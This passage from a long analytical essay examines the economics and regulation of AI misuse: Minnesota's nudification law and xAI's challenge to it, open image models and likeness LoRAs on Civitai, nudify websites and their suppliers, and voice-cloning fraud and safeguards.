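xAI argues that the law restricts images because of what they show. American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such a restriction, which means that the state must prove that it has a compelling aim and has chosen the least restrictive way to pursue it. xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent. Its quarrel is with the method. It says that existing laws already deal with the people who make and share the images, including a Minnesota law on deepfakes.

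The state replies that it is regulating a tool. xAI itself describes Grok's pictures as images "that users create", so in the state's view the speech, if there is any, belongs to the users. The state cites an earlier case about software for breaking copy protection, in which the judges likened supplying the software to selling lock picks to people who want to break into a bookshop. If the courts agree, they will apply a milder test, and Minnesota will have to show only that the law serves a substantial interest without burdening far more speech than necessary.

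The Attorney General's Office also contends that xAI cannot speak for its users, because its own rules forbid them to nudify real people. This reasoning is convincing for users who want to fake a nude image of a classmate, but less so for those who want an edit that xAI would allow but the state might penalise. The overbreadth argument concerns the rights of this second group.

### Edits that harm nobody

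In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) calls undressing apps "bad" and thinks society should shun them, but argues that Minnesota's ban is far too broad. It has no consent condition, so it could apply when people edit photographs of themselves. xAI similarly complains that the ban could cover satire and ordinary swimwear. Gizmodo mentions one of the company's examples, an AI image of Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker and former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

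The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, backed an earlier version of the bill in February but opposed the final one. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), it accepted that these images can harm the people in them and said it had hoped for remedies like those for defamation. It concluded that the legislature had failed to balance such remedies against free speech.

The state argues that the realism test exempts all satire and parody, because no reasonable person takes a parody for fact. That goes too far, because the test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person. A viewer might well know that two governors never wrestled and still believe that the bare thighs in the image are theirs. The state's fallback argument is that anyone can make the same joke in Photoshop, but that is true only of people who know how to use it.

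The Attorney General's Office says that the law doesn't cover a picture of a competitive swimmer who chose to appear in a Speedo, but does cover one of a fully dressed man whom a program has put into a Speedo. A provider can therefore face a $500,000 penalty for a picture with no nudity in the everyday sense. But a narrower ban would have missed many of the images that Grok posted in January, which put women into bikinis and underwear. Legislators could hardly cover those images without also covering some harmless joke pictures of men in swimwear.

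The critics have the better case on consent. The state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, so she loses only one way of making it. That does not explain why the law should penalise the provider when she prefers to use its tool. Masnick notes that when Minnesota's supreme court upheld a law on sharing intimate images, it had already explained how to write one that survives strict scrutiny, and that the legislature ignored this. A defence for images whose subject had agreed would not have reduced the protection for victims such as Guistolise.

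xAI is challenging the law as a whole, so it may lose even if it shows that some applications of the law go too far. It has to show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The state points out that xAI gives no figures for harmless edits but plenty for harmful ones. According to the company's complaint, in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts, sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and counted 244 arrests. xAI presumably offered these numbers to show its diligence, but the state cites them as proof that the company can recognise illegal use and has not stopped it.

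### Why lawful edits may disappear too

xAI told the court that, faced with a $500,000 penalty and no safe harbour, it had "no practical choice but to restrict Grok Imagine's image-editing features". A company suing to overturn a law has every reason to exaggerate what compliance would involve. The arithmetic is nevertheless on its side.

Suppose that 20,000 of the imaginary developer's subscribers live in Minnesota. Each month they make 10,000 requests that the law forbids, and the developer's filter stops all but ten. If the developer turned off image editing in the state, one in ten of these subscribers would cancel, which would cost it $20,000 a month. Ten maximum penalties would cost $5 million. So the developer would lose less money by turning editing off if it expects each image that gets through to have more than a 0.4% chance of drawing the maximum penalty, even though its filter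 stops 99.9% of forbidden requests and nearly everyone who loses the feature wanted it for something innocent.

A safe harbour would change that choice. If the state excused providers whose filters met a published standard, the developer would owe nothing for the ten failures and could keep the feature. The victims of those ten images could not then sue under this law unless legislators waived only the penalty. The state would also have to update the standard as users learned to evade the filters. A lower maximum penalty would be simpler. At $5,000 an image, the developer would give up on editing only if it expected at least a 40% chance of paying.

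The state argues that xAI can easily avoid the problem, because one of the company's own witnesses said xAI can deactivate the image-editing feature selectively. Switching off the feature is easy, but it also blocks permitted edits, such as restoring family photographs. Blocking only the forbidden edits requires a filter, which might fail.

Requiring that the provider knew about the misuse would also soften the law. Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the Eighth Circuit may decide how much knowledge or intent the Constitution demands. A knowledge requirement would spare a developer whose good filter occasionally fails. But it could also reward a developer that avoids learning about misuse, which strict liability does not do. X had already filed risk reports that did not mention Grok.

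### What changed in Minnesota

Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. This is consistent with xAI's statement to the court that it would suspend features for users in the state. The company does not seem to have advertised the change. Masnick could find no announcement on 3 August, two days after the law took effect.

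A restriction apparently followed the threat of a penalty within about five weeks, before the state had collected any money. Masnick saw no sign in early August that Ellison's office had sought a fine, and reports of the October pause do not mention one either. In January, the company had acted only after losing markets and facing worldwide outrage.

The law's effect on victims is harder to judge. A restriction limited to users in Minnesota does not stop a man in Wisconsin from making a fake nude image of a woman in Minneapolis. The legislature partly anticipated this by giving the state's courts jurisdiction whenever the person suing lives in Minnesota, so blocking local users may not remove all of xAI's liability risk. Users in Minnesota could also switch to another tool. A large American company has much more to lose from the penalty than an anonymous foreign website, so the law may push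 misusers towards such websites.

The pause weakens xAI's reason to keep the restrictions but may not remove it, because if Minnesota eventually wins, the state might try to penalise uses that took place during the appeal. xAI now says that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, and it has begun suing users it says evaded them.

### Takedowns and the European ban

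xAI offers the federal Take It Down Act as a less restrictive alternative. The act gives victims a way to have intimate images removed from platforms. Minnesota objects that somebody must first find the image, and that it must be on a site with a removal process. The state believes the injury to the victim's dignity begins when the program makes the picture, so she has already been harmed by the time it can be removed.

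A takedown duty also does little to change the developer's financial incentives. The platform pays for handling complaints, and the company whose model made the image may pay nothing. On X, the platform and the developer were the same company, but an image made privately in an app might never appear on a platform that could remove it. However, a takedown duty doesn't restrict the editing tool, so people can still use it for harmless edits such as restoring family photographs.

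The European Union's ban on such systems, now in force, is closer to Minnesota's, but it covers only images made without the person's consent and caps fines according to the developer's revenue. A European developer can therefore work out the largest fine it could face and decide whether to keep offering image editing. For SpaceX, the cap would be about $1.3 billion if regulators counted all of its 2025 revenue. Minnesota's maximum penalties would exceed that after about 2,600 unlawful uses.

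The consent condition formally answers Masnick's main objection, but it may make less difference to users. A developer cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed to the edit, and a misuser can falsely claim consent by ticking a box. Unless the developer checks identities, perhaps by comparing the photograph with a live picture of the user, its safest course under the European rule is to refuse to undress anyone who looks real, as it is in Minnesota.

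## Open image models and nudify services

Minnesota's penalty can change what a company does with a model it runs on its own computers. But many undressing tools run on open-weight image models, which developers can't restrict after release, and the people who build undressing services from them have little reason to add restrictions. So most of the pressure has fallen on other companies that share files, host websites, take payments or sell advertising.

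### Taking nudity out of the training data

In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its family of open image models. Fortune (2022) reported that the company had removed sexual images from the training data and made celebrities harder to depict. A model trained on few images of naked bodies generates them badly, and a user can't fix that by switching off a filter. According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, defended removing the sexual images by saying that no critic could explain why it made sense to publish a model that included both sexual content and images of children.

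Many users objected. A moderator of one Discord community argued that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing certain things, and other users expected picture quality to fall. Mostaque answered that people could train the model further on sexual images themselves. Some users were counting on that, including one quoted by Creative Bloq who told the others not to worry, because they would be able to generate their "favorite celeb naked soon".

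Users could also keep using the old version. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) noted in *Deepfakes on Demand* that version 1.5, which predates the change, still had more than three million downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face about two years later. Version 2.0 was not among the two most popular. Most of those downloads may have been innocent, and an old version can stay popular because other software depends on it.

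Stability AI had little financial reason to restrict the model. *M*, the revenue from misusers, and *s*, the share of the harm it had to pay for, were both close to zero, as is usual for a free download. The restriction also lost it goodwill among legitimate users. Claims over images of children were the most likely to raise *s*, and the company is now a defendant in the class action over such images. Mostaque may also have thought it wrong to publish the model unchanged.

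### Files that reproduce one person

An image model has learned what people look like in general, but it can't draw a particular private person on request. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, can teach the model one face with little computation. It leaves the large grids of numbers in the original model unchanged, adds much smaller grids beside them, and adjusts only those until the combined model reproduces the person in a set of photographs.

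Where the original model multiplies by a large matrix *W*, the adapted model multiplies by *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000, they contain 16,000 in total, or 1.6% as many. *B* and *A* therefore fit in a small file that does nothing alone but works for anyone who has the original model. People also use this technique for harmless purposes, such as imitating a style of drawing.

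Hawkins and colleagues counted how many of these files depict real people. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" in records up to December 2024 from Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in about two years, and 80% carried the LoRA tag. Separately, they examined 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and a newer open model, Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from the names and descriptions that 2,083 of these variants were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women.

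Not all of the women were famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags that linked their subjects to Instagram, and one of the women had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The study can't show how many downloads led to sexual images, because the researchers read descriptions and did not run the models. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude". But Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so makers had a reason not to advertise that use. Its rules covered the sample pictures on a model's page more than what the model could generate, so a maker could comply by posting a few modest portraits. The count also misses models shared privately, and one downloaded model can generate any number of images.

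One developer can do little alone to stop this misuse. In August 2024, Black Forest Labs released Flux, a competitor to Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. In the sample that the researchers labelled by hand, 29% of Flux variants depicted real people, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion variants. Even if Stability AI had been able to withdraw all its old versions, users could have built on Flux instead.

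### How payment companies changed Civitai

Civitai could profit from likeness models in a way that Stability AI could not. Its users bought a virtual currency called Buzz to generate images. They could also offer it as a reward for the best model of a chosen person, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. In at least one case that person was a private individual. The makers earned little from tips. Hawkins and colleagues put the total for all the "Celebrity" models at about $1,500, or a hundredth of a cent per download, so most makers must have had motives other than money.

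Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai first stopped people from earning money with content that showed real people, and it made that content harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). It still lost its card processor, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer buy Buzz by card or start new memberships (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The same month, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

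The imaginary developer takes in $10 million a month and would lose $400,000 of that by restricting misuse. Restricting would be cheaper if refusing to do so created more than a 4% chance of losing all card payments. The developer would have this incentive even if no victim traced an image or won a lawsuit.

But payment companies do not reliably protect third parties. Stripe had earlier processed payments for Civitai while refusing to serve sex workers, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. Under pressure, Civitai also removed content about fetishes involving bodily fluids, which need not depict any real person. Payment companies seem to respond to the risk of embarrassment, which only sometimes coincides with harm to third parties.

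Many makers moved their models to a competing site. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that by July that site had "temporarily" restricted pornography and depictions of celebrities, again because of payment companies. Others chose Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes more than 5,000 models that users re-uploaded there after Civitai banned them. Hugging Face forbids publishing content without the consent of the people it depicts, but Hawkins and colleagues had already found that the site seemed to enforce this rule mainly after complaints.

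Five thousand files are about 15% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Makers were adding some 2,400 a month by the end of 2024. At that rate, Civitai would have had about 46,000 by the time of the ban, and 5,000 would be 11% of them. Those 5,000 could account for a larger share of downloads, because users probably saved the most popular files first. Copies also remain on other sites and on people's own computers. Still, most of the files once available on Civitai did not reappear on Hugging Face.

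### The business of undressing people

Most people who want a fake nude of someone they know upload a photograph to a website that generates the image, rather than training a model themselves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identifies 181 such websites, with 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The sites usually offer one to five free images, then charge as little as $1 a picture or $10 to $20 for a monthly subscription.

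*M* is nearly the whole income of a service that exists to undress people without their consent, so restricting misuse would mean closing. The operators also try to keep *s* low by making themselves hard to find, since an operator nobody can find is effectively judgment-proof. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online abuse, identified 14 companies behind the sites and found none registered in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership. One operates through registrations in England and Belize, under terms governed by Estonian law. Of the 163 sites accessible from Britain, only two checked that visitors were adults, although Britain has required pornographic sites to do so since July 2025.

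Revenue figures are only partial. The institute cites an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. Together the apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million, or about 17 cents a download. Some of that money must have come from other uses of the apps. One website claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions to people who brought it customers. It pays them at most 40% of sales, so those customers must have spent at least $6.5 million.

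These businesses depend on well-known suppliers. Lakatos and Mantzarlis, writing for Indicator, a publication about digital deception, examined 85 nudify sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found signs of the payment companies Square, Stripe and PayPal, each on between 20 and 39 sites, but a company's logo doesn't prove that the site has an account with it. Its researchers also followed the payments on 28 sites and found that some "pay by card" options led to cryptocurrency intermediaries, which made it harder for card companies to identify the merchants.

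A hosting company loses only one small customer when it refuses a nudify site, so *M* is tiny. Its main expense is *F*, because it has to find the site among many ordinary ones. But *s* is also close to zero for the host, since victims rarely know it is involved. The institute found no evidence that the suppliers knew what they were supporting, though ignorance becomes a weaker excuse each time a researcher publishes a list of nudify sites.

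Advertising is a harder case because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already knows about the problem. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, the maker of the CrushAI apps. That September, Meta sent cease-and-desist notices to 46 companies, according to AdNews' *Meta blocks Nudify apps* (2025). Yet Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for nudify tools on Meta's platforms during 2025, over 9,000 of them after 10 September. It found another 11,336 between February 2026 and the summer. Indicator reported that Meta eventually removed 85.7% of this second group, but ads removed late have already brought in customers and money.

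### Lawsuits, closures and replacements

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024. Chiu's deputy said victims had rarely sued because the images carry no mark linking them to a website (Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024)). A public lawyer can sue over what a site openly sells, without tracing any particular image to it. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Fortune (2024) that the foreign defendants would be hard to bring to justice, but she thought that if they failed to appear, the city might win by default and then obtain orders affecting companies such as domain registrars.

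San Francisco City Attorney Chiu announced that, by June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or inaccessible from California and a company called Briver had settled for $100,000. Eight months later, he told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that 11 were shut "at least in California", so some may still serve customers elsewhere. He also said that a second defendant had settled and that the city expected default judgments against at least three more.

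It is hard to tell whether the closures reduced use. The available counts cover different sites.

| Source of the count | Period | Websites | Visits a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco City Attorney | January to June 2024 | 16 | over 33 million |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | over 10 million |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | 54 million |

Comparing the 2024 figure with Indicator's suggests that visits fell by about 70%, while comparing it with the institute's suggests that they rose by 60%. The institute included face-swapping sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards, so many of the visitors it counted may not have wanted anything sexual. Neither later count is a good measure of what happened to the 16 sites in the lawsuit.

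Indicator's comparison of the same ten sites over time is more useful. Their combined visits rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, while visits to one of the best-known nudify sites more than doubled. If that site was among the ten, the other nine probably lost visits overall. So at least some users seem to have moved to the sites that stayed open, but the total did not jump as it would have if millions of people had lost their usual site and all switched to these ten.

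Counting closures also overstates what enforcement has achieved, because one operator often has several sites and can carry on at another address after losing one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found signs of at least 12 groups of domains under common control among the 28 sites it studied closely. On Telegram, new undressing bots quickly replace those the company removes.

App stores have followed a similar course. Apple and Google deleted most of the apps that the Tech Transparency Project reported in January 2026, but the group could still find others in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). By June, the institute's searches for the usual terms returned nothing. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reported that a month later Chiu demanded that the two companies remove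 13 more apps. An app listed as a photo editor can stay in the store even when searches for the usual terms no longer find it.

Prosecutors have also seized domains. In September 2026 Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 that sold fake pornography of about 1,200 people, most of them public figures. The investigation began with one woman's complaint. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reported that prosecutors had charged no one and that Bragg acknowledged there were many more such sites. Bragg wanted to focus on the companies that host the content, which are easier to find than the operators and have more to lose.

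### How many misusers give up

Restriction can be worthwhile even with so many replacements available. The filter in the invented example had a net benefit to society until displacement reached 99.2%. The evidence on images is patchy, but none of it suggests a figure that high.

Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded a likeness model to Civitai, half had uploaded only one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Heavy uploaders are the most likely to move a whole collection to another site, but someone who made one file two years ago may not notice that it has gone. The proportion of makers who stopped was therefore probably higher than the proportion of files that disappeared.

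Requests to Grok also fell after its restrictions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts on X from November 2025 to 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. About 33,000 were from February and 15,000 from March, when Grok seemed to have stopped complying. The restrictions do not explain the whole fall, because requests had peaked by 11 January, three days before the full block, and many users may have lost interest. The posts also do not show how many people went to nudify sites instead. Monthly visits to those sites before and after the block would help answer this, but the institute gives only a total for the three months around it.

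The institute's figures on how visitors arrive suggest how much traffic the sites would lose if they were harder to find. Of 161 million visits to the ten largest sites over three months, 52.5% were direct, mostly by people who presumably knew the address. Another 25% came from search engines and 16% from links on other websites. All three search engines the institute tested returned nudify tools on the first page, whereas six leading chatbots refused to list any. If the search results and links disappeared and half of the people who relied on them gave up, the ten sites would lose about 33 million visits, a fifth of the total. Ads on websites accounted for under 3% of visits, so removing them would matter less, unless many of the direct visitors had first found the site through an ad.

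Cutting off payments to nudify sites does little to directly stop a boy who wants one picture of a classmate, because he can use a free trial. But it can make free trials unprofitable, since paying customers cover their cost.

Payment companies have no influence over the most determined misusers. The institute describes people who download open models, run them at home and share the results anonymously. This takes some skill, which should exclude most casual users. But on 4chan, skilled users make images for strangers in return for praise, and 43% of the posts that the institute collected from one board were requests for undressing. A man who can't use a nudify site may therefore still get an image there, but he has to post the woman's photograph, sometimes with her name, where other people can save it and make more images.

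## Voice cloning and impersonation

ElevenLabs, Speechify and their competitors sell voice cloning using models that they run on their own computers, so they can refuse a customer, which the makers of open image models cannot do. ElevenLabs has restricted cloning since 2023, but its rules have protected famous people more than ordinary people.

### From a short clip to a fraud

A cloning model learns how speech sounds in general from recordings of many speakers. Given a clip of a new person, it picks out what distinguishes that voice, such as its pitch and accent, and can then use the voice to read aloud whatever the user types. Speechify needs 5 to 60 seconds of audio and sells cloning from $19 a month, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan noted in letters to four cloning companies that newer software can also change a caller's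 voice during a live conversation (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

A cloned voice can harm both the person it imitates and the person who believes it. When a scammer imitates a grandson to rob his grandmother, she loses the money. In other cases, the person imitated has more to lose. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes a Maryland school's athletic director who reportedly faked a recording of the principal making racist remarks.

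A court sent a New York man to prison in 2025 for his part in stealing about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, who thought their relatives were in trouble. One victim remembered "my son's voice full of terror". The evidence that the thieves used AI seems to come mainly from the victims, and scammers were imitating young relatives long before voice cloning existed, so some voices that people report as clones may have been human. But a good copy must make the trick more persuasive. One New Yorker told Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation where Brookman works, about ignoring a bank teller's warning because the caller seemed so clearly to be a grandson.

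Scammers have used cloned voices to trick employees into transferring money. In 2019 a manager at a British energy company wired more than $240,000 to a foreign account because he thought his boss had told him to. A year later a bank manager in Hong Kong authorised $35 million in transfers after a cloned voice impersonated a client. Both frauds happened before ElevenLabs released its first model, so well-funded thieves did not need a cheap online service. Such services probably help small-time scammers more.

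Developers earn trivial amounts from these customers. ElevenLabs charged about $5 to make a clone in 2025. If a scammer used one to steal $20,000, the company would have earned 0.025% of that amount. So *M*, the revenue from misusers, is a poor reason to tolerate them, and the cost of running checks and the loss of honest customers matter more. But *s*, the share of the harm that the developer pays for, is also close to zero, because a cloned voice, like a fake photograph, is hard to trace to its developer.

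### The paywall and the Biden call

In January 2023, people used free, anonymous ElevenLabs accounts to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. Within days, the company restricted cloning to paying customers. The people misusing it had paid nothing, so ElevenLabs lost no revenue from them. Its main loss was honest users who might have subscribed after trying cloning for free. X tried the same restriction with Grok three years later.

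The paywall did not stop a more serious misuse a year later. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, arranged the calls. According to *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (Starks, 2024), Kramer needed only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. Reuters reported that Kramer said he paid another $500 to have the calls sent and wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI in campaigns.

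Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, concluded that the deepfake audio of Biden was almost certainly made with ElevenLabs' tools. ElevenLabs then traced the user and suspended the account, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). ElevenLabs already required a credit card for voice cloning.

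The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, punished two of the parties involved. *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024) fined the consultant $6 million. According to the FCC, Kramer had hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which used another firm, Life Corp., to send the calls through a carrier called Lingo Telecom. The FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million but settled for $1 million and a compliance plan, according to Mintz (2024), a law firm.

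Lingo told the FCC that it had carried 3,978 calls, but the authorities put the total at about 9,581, according to CyberScoop. Lingo agreed to pay about $250 for each call it admitted carrying, while Kramer's fine came to about $630 for each call in the authorities' count. Kramer had until the end of October 2024 to pay before facing action by the Justice Department, according to *$6 Million Fine Confirmed for Consultant Behind Election-Related Robocalls* (In Compliance Magazine). It is unclear whether he paid. A $6 million fine may be more than a single consultant can afford, which would make him partly judgment-proof.

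ElevenLabs does not seem to have paid anything. The FCC punished Kramer for making the calls appear to come from a local political operative's number, and Lingo for failing to check its customer and authenticate the calls properly. ElevenLabs supplied only the voice, so these rules did not apply to it. Telecompetitor reported that the FCC had also ruled that scam robocalls with cloned voices are illegal unless the person called has agreed to receive them, which puts the duty on whoever makes the calls.

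The scandal did not drive away investors either. In the same week, the company announced $80 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, told Murphy and colleagues that five of its 40 employees worked on content moderation and that 99% of uses were positive. The company also said it had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If the remaining 1% of uses accounted for 1% of the audio, that would be a year of audio, enough for about 800,000 messages as long as the 39 seconds of audio that Pindrop analysed. Not all of it would be fraud, but a small percentage of a popular product's uses can still be a lot of misuse.

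### Four ticked boxes and two spoken phrases

*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a Consumer Reports assessment published in March 2025, describes researchers' attempts to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available recordings. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which required users only to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. The other two products, Descript and Resemble AI, required the user to speak a specific phrase first.

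The researchers chose cheap or free products with varying safeguards, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole industry. They tested what each company asked of its customers but did not measure how much fraud resulted.

Companies that were stricter about consent were not always stricter about identity. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript let people open an account with just a name, an email address or both. Descript did more than ElevenLabs to establish that the speaker agreed, but it knew less about its customer if a clone was misused. Only Resemble AI asked for a spoken phrase and also required more than a name and email address.

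According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, ElevenLabs replied that it already screened customers, blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures, and used a "voice CAPTCHA", a spoken check on the user. The researchers had met no technical check of consent when they made their clone, so the spoken check presumably applied only to some kinds of cloning. ElevenLabs also said it was adding signed metadata, a label inside the audio file that records its origin.

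The block on public figures would have helped Biden, but a list of famous people cannot include every private person whose voice might be cloned, such as a grandson in New Hampshire. The company had a stronger financial reason to protect famous people, because journalists notice when someone impersonates a president and can embarrass the company.

### Preventing, tracing and detecting clones

A safeguard can prevent a clone, help to identify its maker afterwards, or help other people recognise the audio as fake. The table groups Consumer Reports' recommended measures by which of these they do best. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers each measure drives away, so the last column shows only the kind of drawback to expect.

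| Safeguard | Main job | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker reads out a unique script | Prevent | A minute of reading, but it excludes people who want to restore a lost voice from old recordings |
| The company blocks famous voices | Prevent | None for most people, but satirists lose some of their targets |
| A filter blocks phrases common in scams | Prevent | False refusals, for example when a bank makes a training video about fraud |
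| Employees supervise each clone | Prevent | A delay and probably a higher price |
| The customer gives a payment card | Identify | Loss of anonymity, and no access for people without a card |
| The company adds a watermark to the audio | Detect | Almost none, unless the customer wants to pass the voice off as human |
| The company offers a tool that recognises its own audio | Detect | None |

The spoken script is easy for most customers, because a person who wants to clone his own voice can read a few sentences aloud. It is more awkward for a film studio dubbing an actor who has agreed but is not in the building, and impossible for someone who has lost the ability to speak. An employee could approve such exceptions by hand, which would increase *F*, the cost of running the restriction, but keep some of the customers the developer would otherwise lose.

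Payment details help a company identify someone who misuses voice cloning far more than they prevent the misuse. The card requirement didn't stop someone from cloning Biden's voice. The company could find the account within days, but voters had already heard the message by then.

Someone also has to work out which company's software made a recording before that company can search its accounts for the customer responsible. ElevenLabs had a public tool for this in January 2024. When Murphy and colleagues ran the recording of the Biden call through it, the result was a 2% chance that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. After Pindrop cleaned up the recording, the result was an 84% match. Telephone recordings lose some of the detail the tool relies on, so it worked worst on the kind of audio a fraud victim is most likely to have.

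Even a perfect detector would do little for a grandmother during a call unless her phone company or bank ran it for her. ElevenLabs has shared data with Reality Defender, which sells detection software to businesses. Biometric Update reported that more than 295 hours of ElevenLabs audio made up about a fifth of the material Reality Defender used to train its system.

A company that watermarks its audio makes it easier for victims to connect a fraud with its product, which raises *s*, while a competitor that adds no watermark stays anonymous. A legal requirement removes that disadvantage if it applies to everyone. The EU's AI Act required ElevenLabs to put a machine-readable mark on its synthetic audio by 2 December 2026, according to *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer* (Dina, 2026).

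The consent checks would not stop a scammer who doesn't need to imitate a specific person. In a letter to ElevenLabs, Hassan pointed out that the company advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", which a romance scammer could use without cloning anybody. Only filtering what users make the voices say, or reviewing suspicious accounts, could catch that.

### Many questions from officials, few penalties

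By August 2025, more than 75,000 people had signed a petition asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, to investigate cloning companies and resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals (Consumer Reports, *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*). In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint against Speechify with the FTC and state attorneys general. Speechify now asks the speaker to read a script, which it did not do in the 2025 test, but the federation alleges that this gives no real protection. The FTC does not seem to have announced a case against Speechify or any of the other five companies.

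Brookman argued that the FTC could bring such a case under existing law. It had already sued QChex, which let customers create cheques on any bank account without verifying that the account was theirs. The agency won because QChex had failed to take reasonable precautions against an obvious fraud. The comparison with voice cloning is a good one because both services convincingly imitate someone else's authority. The test is milder than strict liability because it requires only precautions that are worth their cost.

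But winning might not raise *s* by much. The FTC cannot impose a fine for most violations of the relevant law, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away much of its power to recover victims' money. Brookman told the senators that the agency had 1,221 employees to cover both competition and consumer protection, down from 1,746 in 1979.

In April 2026, Senator Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and the video company VEED to ask how many users they had banned for scams, how often their blocks on famous voices worked, and who was liable under their contracts if a customer misused a clone. ElevenLabs told Axios that it blocked the cloning of celebrities and public figures and used automated and human reviews (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). The other three did not immediately respond. Honest answers to Hassan's questions would show more about whether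 the safeguards work than a list of features does.

In July, Deborah Del Mastro of California told a Senate committee how scammers cloned her daughter's voice during a five-and-a-half-hour ordeal, according to IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026).

PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) reported that the committee advanced the bill in June. The bill would give people a federal right over AI copies of their voice and likeness, and platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The bill could help singers whose imitators publish songs online. It would probably help fraud victims less, because scam calls do not pass through such platforms.

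Some states already have laws that might apply to developers. The Consumer Federation of America cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices, and laws against digital forgery in Pennsylvania and Washington. But the states' broadest recent effort targeted telephone companies. In late July 2026, fifty attorneys general supported an FCC proposal to make carriers check their customers more carefully, according to Kelley Drye's *AG Chronicles* (2026). Lingo's $1 million settlement shows why officials might prefer to pursue carriers, which they already regulate and can easily find. Stricter carriers could also block calls made with any cloning tool, including an open-source one.

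Those open-source tools limit what pressure on ElevenLabs or Speechify can achieve. Claburn reports that Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, accepted that they complicate matters but still thought American companies should do better. She is probably right, because casual scammers, like casual users of nudify sites, may not bother to install software at home. No study has followed misusers after a company refused them, so it is unknown how many switch to other tools.

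### What ElevenLabs's growth shows

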